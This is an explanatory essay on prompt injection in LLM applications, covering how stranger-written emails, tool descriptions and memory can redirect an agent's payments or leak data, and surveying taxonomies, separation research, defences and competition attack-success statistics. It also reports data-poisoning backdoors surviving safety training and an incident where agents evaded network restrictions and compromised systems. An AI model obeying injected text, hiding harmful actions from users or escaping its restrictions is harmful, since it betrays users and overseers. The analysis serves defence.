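# Attack and defence in applications built on language models: which is easier, and where protection has to sit

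## How these applications work and how they are attacked

A large language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Companies turn it into an application by adding instructions, data and often tools. The application might answer customers' questions, write code, fill in web forms or handle a person's email. Many applications read text written by strangers, such as web pages, incoming messages and shared documents, and many also act on their users' behalf. Anyone who can add text to the model's input can therefore try to steer it. The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's.

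No single party controls every part of an application built on a language model. The company that trains the model rarely builds every application that uses it, and the company that builds an application doesn't control what emails its customers receive. So if these attacks are easier to carry out than to stop, it also matters where in the product the protection has to sit and who has to pay for it.

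### One sequence of text

Each time an application calls its model, it sends a single sequence of text. This usually begins with the system prompt, in which the developer describes what the application is for and how it should behave. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then the conversation so far, the user's latest request, and any material the application has fetched to help with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces many of the weaknesses in these applications to this arrangement. Because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, an attacker who controls some of the data can use it to deliver instructions. The taxonomy compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old problem in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a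 database command.

Fetched material reaches the model in several ways. In retrieval-augmented generation, the application searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and pastes them into the sequence before the model answers. Some applications also have a memory, which consists of notes they save in one session and paste into later ones. Some have tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox, loading a web page, running code or sending a payment.

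To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions in this way. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, describes a loop in which the agent reasons, calls a tool, receives the result and reasons again, until the model returns a final answer. The loop makes agents useful, but once a tool fetches a stranger's text, that text is in the input to every later decision.

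### An invoice and a stranger's message

Take an email assistant at a small firm. The bookkeeper asks it to pay this month's invoice from the print shop. The assistant can search the mailbox, open messages, send email and make payments. A normal run goes roughly like this:

1. The application sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the bookkeeper's request.
2. The model writes a tool call that searches the mailbox for invoices. The application runs the search and appends a list of matching messages.
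3. The model opens the likely ones, and their full text joins the sequence. One is the print shop's invoice. Another comes from a stranger.
4. The model writes a tool call for a payment, with an amount and an account number.
5. The payment software executes it, and the model tells the bookkeeper that the invoice is paid.

Suppose the stranger's message includes instructions for the assistant to send the money to another account. The danger comes at step 4. The payment software receives a well-formed request whether the account number comes from the real invoice or from the stranger.

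The bookkeeper may not notice, because she mostly sees step 5. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition centred on attacks that users don't notice. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, similar to the invoice case, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email leads it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Most agents keep a log of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues judge these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

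How the bookkeeper words her request also matters. Ma and colleagues sort user requests by how much they pin down:

- A fully specified request names both the action and its details: pay this amount to this account.
- A request with open parameters names the action and leaves the details to the content, as when the bookkeeper says to pay the invoice and the assistant has to look up the account.
- A request with an open action defers to the content altogether, such as an instruction to deal with whatever the latest message asks for.

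They found that attacks succeeded far more often when the request left the action open than when it named one. They also observed that typical requests fall into the less precise categories, because people delegate to avoid spelling things out. The invoice request has open parameters. The correct account number is itself in an email, so a developer cannot use the simplest fix, which would be to forbid the assistant to act on anything it reads in an email.

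Invoice fraud is older than language models, and a forged bill can fool a human clerk. With prompt injection, the fraudster's text may change which task the assistant carries out, as well as a detail of the task. The same message that redirects a payment could, with other wording, make the assistant forward the firm's correspondence. The distinction is not sharp, and Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful whether the agent calls a tool the user never asked for or calls the right tool with arguments the attacker chose.

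### Who controls which part

Five parties build, run or use the assistant. The model maker trains the model. The developer builds the application. The platform supplies the browser, operating system or cloud it runs on. The deployer, in this case the firm, puts the assistant to use, and the user gives it tasks. The table shows who controls each part of the assistant.

| Part | In the invoice example | Who controls it |
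|---|---|---|
| The model | The general-purpose model behind the assistant | Model maker |
| System prompt | Instructions to help with the firm's correspondence | Developer |
| Tool descriptions | Text explaining the mailbox and payment tools | Developer, or an outside supplier of the tool |
| Permissions | Which accounts the assistant may pay from, and how much | Developer, platform and deployer |
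| Request | "Pay the print shop's invoice" | User |
| Tool results | The text of the messages | Anyone who can send the firm an email |
| Memory | A saved note of the print shop's usual account | The application, drawing on whatever it read earlier |

None of the five parties writes the messages. Untrusted content is any text or image that may come from someone other than the user or developer, even if it is harmless. Ma and colleagues place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. They treat the user, the model and the software that runs the tools as honest, but assume that any review, web page or email may come from an adversary. The agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it. These assumptions suit the bookkeeper's assistant but fit a public chatbot on a shop's website less well, because the chatbot's user may be the attacker.

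Vassilev and colleagues point out that a small number of general-purpose models support a very wide range of applications, so a weakness in one model can reach every product built on it. Each application also adds its own exposure, for example when its developer gives the model a payment tool that the model maker did not provide.

### Where the hostile text enters

An attacker can type the text into the application, which is direct injection, or plant it in content that the application later reads for an innocent user, which is indirect injection. Almost anything an agent reads could hide the planted text. Dziemian and colleagues placed their injection points in message and review fields in tool results, comments and configuration files in code repositories, and sidebars and advertisements on web pages, all places where an outsider could plausibly write. Vassilev and colleagues add that attackers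 may use parts of a page or document that a human reader never sees.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious way in, because they look like part of the application even though an outside supplier may have written them. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises a category of risk in which compromised tools, prompts or plugins alter an agent's behaviour or expose data. Attackers can also use an assistant's memory. Hostile text that the assistant saves as a note comes back in later sessions, when the email that carried it may be long gone. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has a separate entry in its catalogue of attacks on AI, *Triggered*, for injected text that stays inactive until a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets it off.

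How easy an attack is to attempt depends largely on the entry point. An attacker needs only an address to email the firm, but to get a doctored tool into the assistant, they must persuade a developer or deployer to install it. That is harder, though one success may then reach every customer.

### What the attacker wants

In the invoice example, the attacker wants to trigger an action, a payment. An attacker may instead want to leak data, for instance by having the assistant send confidential mail to an outside address, or to corrupt an answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which injected text caused an application to summarise sources wrongly, suppress some of them or give information the attacker had specified, and they note that the same methods could promote fraudulent products. An attacker may also want the attack to persist, by getting into memory or by spreading.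 It can spread when an assistant reads a malicious email and sends similar ones to the user's contacts, which Vassilev and colleagues liken to a computer worm.

Their own scheme is more abstract and follows the traditional categories of computer security. Attacks on integrity make the system serve the attacker's ends, and attacks on privacy extract information. Attacks on availability stop legitimate users from getting service, for example by giving the model a very slow task or convincing it that it isn't allowed to use its search function. A further category for generative AI, enabling misuse, covers attempts to get around restrictions on what a system may produce.

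### What the attacker can see

Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's internal parameters, and black-box when the attacker has almost none. Grey-box attacks lie in between. How much an attacker knows depends partly on the model's maker, because anyone can download and study a model whose parameters are openly released. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attacks worked out on such a model sometimes transfer to closed ones. They also list what an attacker may be able to do: send queries, alter resources that the application will read, alter training data, or alter the model itself. The stranger in the invoice example only needs to alter a resource, and can do so by sending an email.

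Published tests make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Competitors in the study by Dziemian and colleagues saw the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew the exact tool call they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know as much, and the study presents its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems right for the attackers' knowledge but less so for their effort, since a well-funded group might try attacks that 464 participants did not try in a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows neither the user's request nor the defence in place and learns only when an injection has worked. They reason that a thief who redirects payments can easily count the money coming in but has no way to count the failed attempts.

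Even that limited signal allows an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how the defended system behaves. A fixed attack is written in advance and reused unchanged against every defence. Both are usually measured by attack success rate, which some researchers compute as the share of attempts that succeed and others as the share of test cases in which any attempt succeeds. The two figures can be very different for the same system. If an attacker fails 99 times on a single test case and then succeeds, the rate is 1% by attempts and 100% by test cases.

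### Jailbreaks, poisoned data and other neighbours

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the action the attacker wants may be an ordinary one. Paying a bill, for example, violates no content policy, so a model that refuses every dangerous question could still pay the wrong account.

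The categories overlap. An attacker can use jailbreaking techniques inside an indirect injection, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and a user can mount a direct injection that involves no forbidden content, the standard example being extraction of the system prompt. Developers sometimes regard these prompts as trade secrets, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of them for certain combinations of model and dataset.

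Official definitions of prompt injection also vary. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* covers only malicious input crafted by an adversary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the security foundation OWASP also counts a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Under this wider definition, an injection needs no attacker, which is useful for a developer looking for faults but too broad for comparing attack with defence.

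Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the material from which a model learns so that the model misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular word or phrase appears. An attacker may also offer a ready-made model that contains such a fault. Vassilev and colleagues cite findings that these hidden faults can survive later fine-tuning and additional safety training. The remedies mostly resemble those for any software supply chain, such as checking that a downloaded dataset matches the one its publisher released, though detecting the fault within a trained model requires newer methods. "Knowledge base poisoning" plants a document in the store from which an application retrieves passages. Because it leaves the model's training untouched, Vassilev and colleagues class it as indirect prompt injection, despite its name.

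### How the attack got its name

The word "injection" comes from SQL injection. The software developer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the section of his blog on the subject, he defines it as an attack on applications built on top of language models, stressing that the targets are applications. In the same year, Perez and Ribeiro studied the direct form, in which a user's input overrides the developer's system prompt. This mainly put the developer at risk, since the chatbot might say something embarrassing or reveal its instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never uses the application and the user is unaware of the attack. The indirect form put users at risk, and the possible harm grew once applications were given tools. By 2025, researchers had found EchoLeak,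 a flaw that let an indirect injection extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Four public taxonomies

Security teams now have several public lists of these attacks to choose from. Four come up constantly, and they do different jobs.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks so that developers and security teams know what to tackle first. The current edition, from OWASP (2026), appeared in August and draws on hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

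1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, and it rose from sixth place to third.

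Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on the OWASP list for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the list on raw incident counts alone. OWASP says teams "fight injection hard", so few clean cases reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because few criminals have tried it yet. The ranking is good evidence of where practitioners see the danger and spend their effort, but weaker evidence of how often anyone suffers a loss.

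OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers systems that act, while its older list was developed around systems that generate content. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the agentic list's first edition to December 9, 2025 and describes the two lists as companions. Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) sets out the entries, which begin with goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. Later entries include poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. The stranger's email would count as prompt injection on the older list and as goal hijacking on the newer one, a label that puts more emphasis on what the agent did next.

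Vassilev and colleagues wrote the NIST taxonomy (NIST AI 100-2) to give later standards and practice guides a common language, and they decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It covers older predictive systems, such as image classifiers, as well as generative ones. It is the best of the four for settling what a word means, but its coverage of agents is out of date. The March 2025 edition gives them two paragraphs and calls security research on them early-stage, which is no longer a fair description.

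MITRE ATLAS catalogues what attackers do at each step of an attack. It follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional hacking techniques. MITRE (2023) intends it for threat assessments and for red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weak points. Its scope extends well beyond language models, and one case study covers an attack on a tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. By August 2026 ATLAS held 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques under 16 tactics, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report wider coverage of agents, a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, and a move to monthly releases. A team testing the invoice assistant would get more from ATLAS than from a top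 ten list, because an attack on a real firm involves reconnaissance and follow-up as well as the injected text.

### Five places for a defence

On one point OWASP and NIST's authors give much the same advice. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current mitigations do not fully protect against every technique, and suggest that developers design applications on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model meets untrusted input. OWASP, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, likewise tells developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to constrain what the model may do and what its output can reach. Any such protection may cost utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the application still completes with a defence in place. An assistant that never pays anyone is safe from the stranger and no help to the bookkeeper. Between the stranger's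 message and the payment, a defence can sit in five places:

- In the model, where the maker can train it to give instructions from the developer and user priority over any that turn up in fetched content.
- Around the text, where the developer can mark untrusted passages as such or install a filter, a separate program or model that inspects what goes into or out of the main model and blocks what it judges hostile.
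- In the design of the system, where the developer can set limits outside the model on which actions may happen or where data may go, for example by allowing payments only to accounts already in the firm's ledger.
- In the product and platform, where suppliers can restrict risky capabilities for everyone, as OpenAI did when it left internet access off by default in its coding agent Codex, a choice that Willison called sensible.
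- With the user, who can word requests precisely, connect fewer accounts, and read each approval prompt, a request to confirm an action before the agent carries it out.

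## Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

The stranger's message can redirect the payment because the model reads it in the same sequence of text as the bookkeeper's request. Databases once had much the same fault, and developers found a complete fix. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models, and there may not be one for current kinds of models.

### The fix for SQL injection

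An application queries a database by sending it a command in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by customer name, and a careless developer builds the command by joining a fixed opening to whatever the visitor typed in the name box. The database receives one piece of text and interprets all of it as SQL. If the visitor typed SQL, the database runs that too, which may expose or alter other customers' records.

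OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends parameterised queries instead. The developer writes the whole command in advance and leaves a placeholder for the value:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The database takes the structure of the command from this line alone, and the application supplies the name separately. If a visitor types SQL into the box, the database only looks for a customer with that name. It doesn't have to detect hostile input, so the protection also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Some developers try to clean up the input instead, but *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US government agencies CISA and the FBI, describes this method as brittle and often bypassed.

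The guarantee is fairly narrow. A placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, so OWASP tells developers to check input used for those names against a list of expected values. A parameterised query also does not check whether a value is the right one. A visitor can replace their own customer number with someone else's without injecting any SQL, and the database will return the record if the application has access to it.

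Many suppliers were also slow to adopt the fix. The database system MySQL has offered it since 2004, yet CISA and the FBI issued their alert in response to recent SQL injection attacks on a file transfer product, which affected thousands of organisations. SQL injection is a solved problem in the sense that any developer who wants to prevent it can.

### What a model does with text

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Many layers then combine information from all the tokens so far, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. In a standard model, the word "pay" has the same embedding whether the bookkeeper or the stranger wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared system prompts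 with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model's vocabulary, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also appeared in the messages.

Software around a chat model labels its input with role tags, special markers that show where the system prompt, a user's message or a tool result begins. The model processes these tags in the same calculation as the text they label. It has learned from examples how to respond to text under each tag, but no separate mechanism makes it respond that way to a message unlike those examples. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore classes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

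A developer cannot simply copy the fix for SQL injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this to grammar. SQL has a formal structure that the developer can set before inserting any values. Ordinary language has no such structure, and model makers train their models to follow instructions written in it.

### The confused deputy

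Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" if someone tricks it into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

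The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that had installed it. The compiler had no way to keep them apart. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the output there.

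The email assistant is in a similar position, since it has the firm's authority to pay and reads text from people without that authority. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this comparison in an NCSC post from December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that the likeness to SQL injection misleads experienced web developers, who may expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. Inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer some instructions, marking passages as data and detecting attacks are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

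He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy. With a model, they can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but may never remove the risk. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

The contrast with Hardy's compiler seems right. One part of the compiler writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so a programmer can give each part the proper authority. A model has no such parts, and it computes the payment request from the bookkeeper's words and the stranger's together. But the argument that "only ever next token" means permanent confusion is weaker. A program that predicts the next token could in principle learn to predict, every time, the response of an assistant that ignores the stranger. The architecture rules out the kind of guarantee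 a database gives, but how often models go wrong without one has to be measured.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure it. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d, and a probe x, which is a short extra request. The separation score is

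sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D is a measure of how much two distributions of output differ and E is the average over many cases. The first term describes the model's output when the probe sits in the data, and the second its output when the probe sits in the instructions. A model that merely joined its two inputs into one string would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

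Nobody can compute this directly, because there are too many possible outputs. The researchers instead chose probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear by accident. In one case the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score covers only the probes that the model answers when they are in its instructions, and gives the share of these that it does not answer when they are in the data. A companion utility score gives the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in its instructions.

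They ran 9,160 such cases on nine models. Without special precautions, separation ranged from 13% for Phi-3-mini to 73% for Gemma-2B. They then tried prompts that told the model which part was data, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. The table gives some results in per cent, with separation first and utility second.

| Model | No precautions | Best prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
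| GPT-4 | 21 / 83 | 95 / 97 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73 / 37 | 92 / 15 | 95 / 30 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 31 / 86 | 50 / 74 | 98 / 52 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44 / 83 | 63 / 60 | 93 / 17 |
| Average of the seven open models | 38 / 68 | 53 / 62 | 96 / 50 |

Fine-tuning produced high separation, but it also made most of the models much less likely to answer a probe that was a proper instruction. Larger or newer models did not separate better than their smaller or older relatives. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models score well partly because they struggle to do two things at once, which would not make them more secure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 avoided the trade-off, since good prompts raised both their separation and their utility, but GPT-4 still answered hundreds of probes that it had been instructed only to process. GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test cases, which may have inflated its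 score.

These models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The test put the data in the user's message, and chat models are trained to obey users, so the scores without precautions may be too harsh. But the probes were harmless questions that nobody had designed to get past a defence, so the test was easier than an attack by someone who wants money.

### Style and labels

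A model can also pass a test of separation for the wrong reason. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a model whose score on one set of adversarial cases rose from 10% to 90% after fine-tuning. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the results suggested that the model had learned to obey certain types of task regardless of role. Adding training examples that broke this association raised the score to 94%.

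In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for such shortcuts inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for each role and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier on these recordings to estimate which role the model assigns to a token. Since the passages were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

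They then applied it to real conversations in four models. In one model, correctly tagged user text registered as user text at almost 100%, and at 88% when the researchers tagged the same text as tool results. Across all four models, the mislabelled text still registered as user text at 76% to 88%, and as tool output at no more than 20%. How the text sounded mattered much more than its label. For system prompts, position mattered more than the label. Text registered less strongly as a system prompt the later it came in the sequence, and inserting the proper tags made no difference.

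The classifier's readings also predicted whether injections would succeed. Across 1,000 trial injections into agents, the group the classifier rated least like user text succeeded 2% of the time, and the group it rated most like user text succeeded 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks and do not reliably identify the source of a text.

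That may be a slight overstatement. The method assumes that a role shows up as a direction in the model's internal activity, and the four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. In another of their tests, ordinary injections hidden in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on all but one model, where the rate was 26%. A model can evidently misjudge where a command came from and still refuse to carry it out. The bookkeeper would need more protection than that, since a request to pay an invoice doesn't look like a familiar attack.

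### Limits in principle

Pant and colleagues try to turn the architectural argument into a theorem. They require that a model's consequential decisions, such as whether to authorise a tool call, depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and not on how it is encoded, so two versions of an email with the same content must lead to the same decision.

The proof starts with the best possible guess at whether a piece of text is trusted, given only the model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, this guess is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two produce identical representations and 1 when their representations never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best guess is wrong 5% of the time. Next, untrusted text has to influence the model's decisions for the model to use it. Finally, training covers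 a finite number of versions of any message, while the possible versions are unlimited, so good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The theorem assumes that all text goes through the same embeddings and computation, that the text carries no tamper-proof label, and that the model itself makes the decision. It also assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the deeper layers. The proof shows that training cannot guarantee perfect prevention, which is a weaker result than Pant and colleagues' conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible. A particular model might still behave correctly on every version, and in their small test, two models refused all five types of attack. A model that obeyed the stranger in every version of the email would also satisfy their requirement, so satisfying it is not quite the same as resisting injection.

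In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter could reliably block text because of its meaning. For text that describes a computer program, they appeal to Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem strictly applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and real computers are finite. But Glukhov and colleagues point to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem remains hard in practice.

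Their second result holds for text of limited length. Suppose a user can have the model disguise its output with any reversible transformation, such as encryption, and the filter cannot identify which one. A disguised forbidden text is still forbidden, because the user can recover the original. But any innocent-looking output might be a forbidden text in disguise, so a perfectly strict filter has to block everything or allow everything.

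This result assumes a very capable model and a user who cooperates with it against the filter, as in a jailbreak. In the invoice example, the user is the victim and the filter inspects incoming mail, which the second result does not cover. It comes closer to describing a leak, where the attacker receives the output. Like Pant and colleagues' theorem, it concerns perfect protection, so it does not rule out a filter that stops most of what real attackers send.

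### Tasks that depend on retrieved instructions

In many useful tasks, the line between instructions and data is unclear, although these arguments mostly depend on there being a correct line that the model fails to follow. Zverev and colleagues open with the example of an email client whose user has asked for a summary of some messages. One harmless message contains a request for a confirmation, and the model sends one. That was a mistake, given what the user had asked for. If the user had asked the client to deal with the messages, sending the confirmation would probably have been right, even with the same wording in the email.

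When a user tells an agent to do what is on her to-do list, she deliberately turns the list into instructions. If colleagues can add to the list, she has also given them some authority over the agent, perhaps without considering how much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several US universities and elsewhere, gives other examples, such as an agent that learns to use a piece of software from its online documentation. An agent forbidden to follow any instruction in retrieved text could not do these tasks. It has to notice each new instruction and decide whether it should follow it.

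Web browsers face a comparable problem because they run code from unfamiliar pages. But a site's owner can declare which sources may supply that code, and the browser limits what the code can do. According to the position paper, an agent often has no good way to tell who wrote an instruction, and nobody has approved the instruction in advance.

Better separation would not prevent every attack, even where the line between instructions and data is clear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that hostile data can still corrupt the details of a tool call when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an attacker could send a forged invoice that contains an account number but no commands. Parameterised queries have the same limitation, because they do not stop a visitor from supplying someone else's customer number.

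### Marking data inside the model

Hope that the model itself can reliably separate instructions from data rests on changing its architecture. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives data tokens different embeddings from instruction tokens. It divides the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "pay" in a stranger's email then enters the model in a different form from "pay" in the bookkeeper's request, and nothing the stranger writes can undo the rotation.

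The researchers tested the design on six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, training them on ordinary instruction examples without any attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of conventional versions that relied on markers and a prompt, mostly with little change in utility. On four sets of indirect injections, average attack success rates by test case fell from 15% to 5%, 15% to 9%, 46% to 28%, and 45% to 36%. When the researchers gave the injected text instruction embeddings, the model obeyed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation made the model less likely to follow injected instructions. An earlier design called ISE, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings, brought no consistent improvement.

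ASIDE falls short of the separation that Pant and colleagues' theorem calls for, though they cite it as an example. The rotation makes the label impossible to forge, but the model still learns from examples what to do with the label, and it still followed many injected instructions. Zverev and colleagues also tested fixed attacks on single exchanges, and they assume that the application knows in advance which text is data. An email client can supply that information, but someone would have to decide whether to rotate the to-do list.

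### A fallible model in a safe system

Both theoretical limits leave room for protection outside the model. Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any system in which separate software authorises the actions, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that a list of pre-approved outputs would work, though it would considerably reduce usefulness. David C likewise wants safeguards that do not depend on a language model. Computer security has long worked this way. An operating system checks each program's requests for files and network connections, so not every program it runs has to be trusted.

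*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as that kind of untrusted program. It also conjectures, without proof, that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Outer boundaries can fail too, as a recent incident discussed in the paper shows. During internal evaluations at OpenAI, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, agents got around network restrictions through a shared software service and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, which is a specific flaw that engineers can find and fix, whereas a model's tendency to trust the wrong source gives them no such definite flaw to repair.

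The invoice assistant can be restricted to paying accounts in the firm's ledger, and that rule holds no matter how badly the stranger's message misleads the model. The rule also blocks the first payment to a new supplier, so somebody has to decide whether the account number in that supplier's email is genuine.

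## What an attack costs and how success grows with attempts

Without a guarantee that the model will resist hostile messages, the safety of the invoice assistant depends on how often such a message works and how many an attacker can send. People usually argue that attack is easier than defence because an attacker chooses when and where to strike, can try again after a failure, and needs only one success. The defender has to stop every attempt, at every point where a stranger's text can enter.

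### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 139 attempts and a 90% chance after 460. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance, eight attempts give slightly better than even odds. If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same odds, so at 0.05% an even chance takes nearly 1,400.

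An attacker can also spread the attempts across many victims. Someone who sends one message to each of 139 firms has an even chance that at least one of them pays, although each firm's risk is only 0.5%. The attacker might reasonably like those odds even if each firm could reasonably accept its own risk.

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success brings in v, the attacker profits on average whenever pv is greater than c. At a success rate of 0.5%, a success takes 200 attempts on average, so even at a dollar each, a stolen payment of $1,000 would leave the attacker $800 ahead. The real cost may be lower. *Notes from Underground*, a survey of criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, reports subscriptions from around $150 a month for tools that put injected text into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. The advertisements don't prove that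 the tools work, and Proofpoint calls it debatable whether an agent would process one of the sample PDFs as its makers intend.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The rates of 0.5% and 8.5% come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several model makers. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. They saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts, including those that nobody submitted.

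Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI generally resisted attacks better than the rest. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Scores on a test of difficult science questions correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

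These figures understate how often the agents did something harmful, because an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final reply also met the contest's other conditions, chiefly concealment. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and Opus 4.5's reply met the other conditions in only 24% of its cases. In the invoice example, a reply that reveals the attack might help the bookkeeper recover the money, but the payment would already have gone out.

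For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the contest ended, and participants did not run out of attacks that worked.

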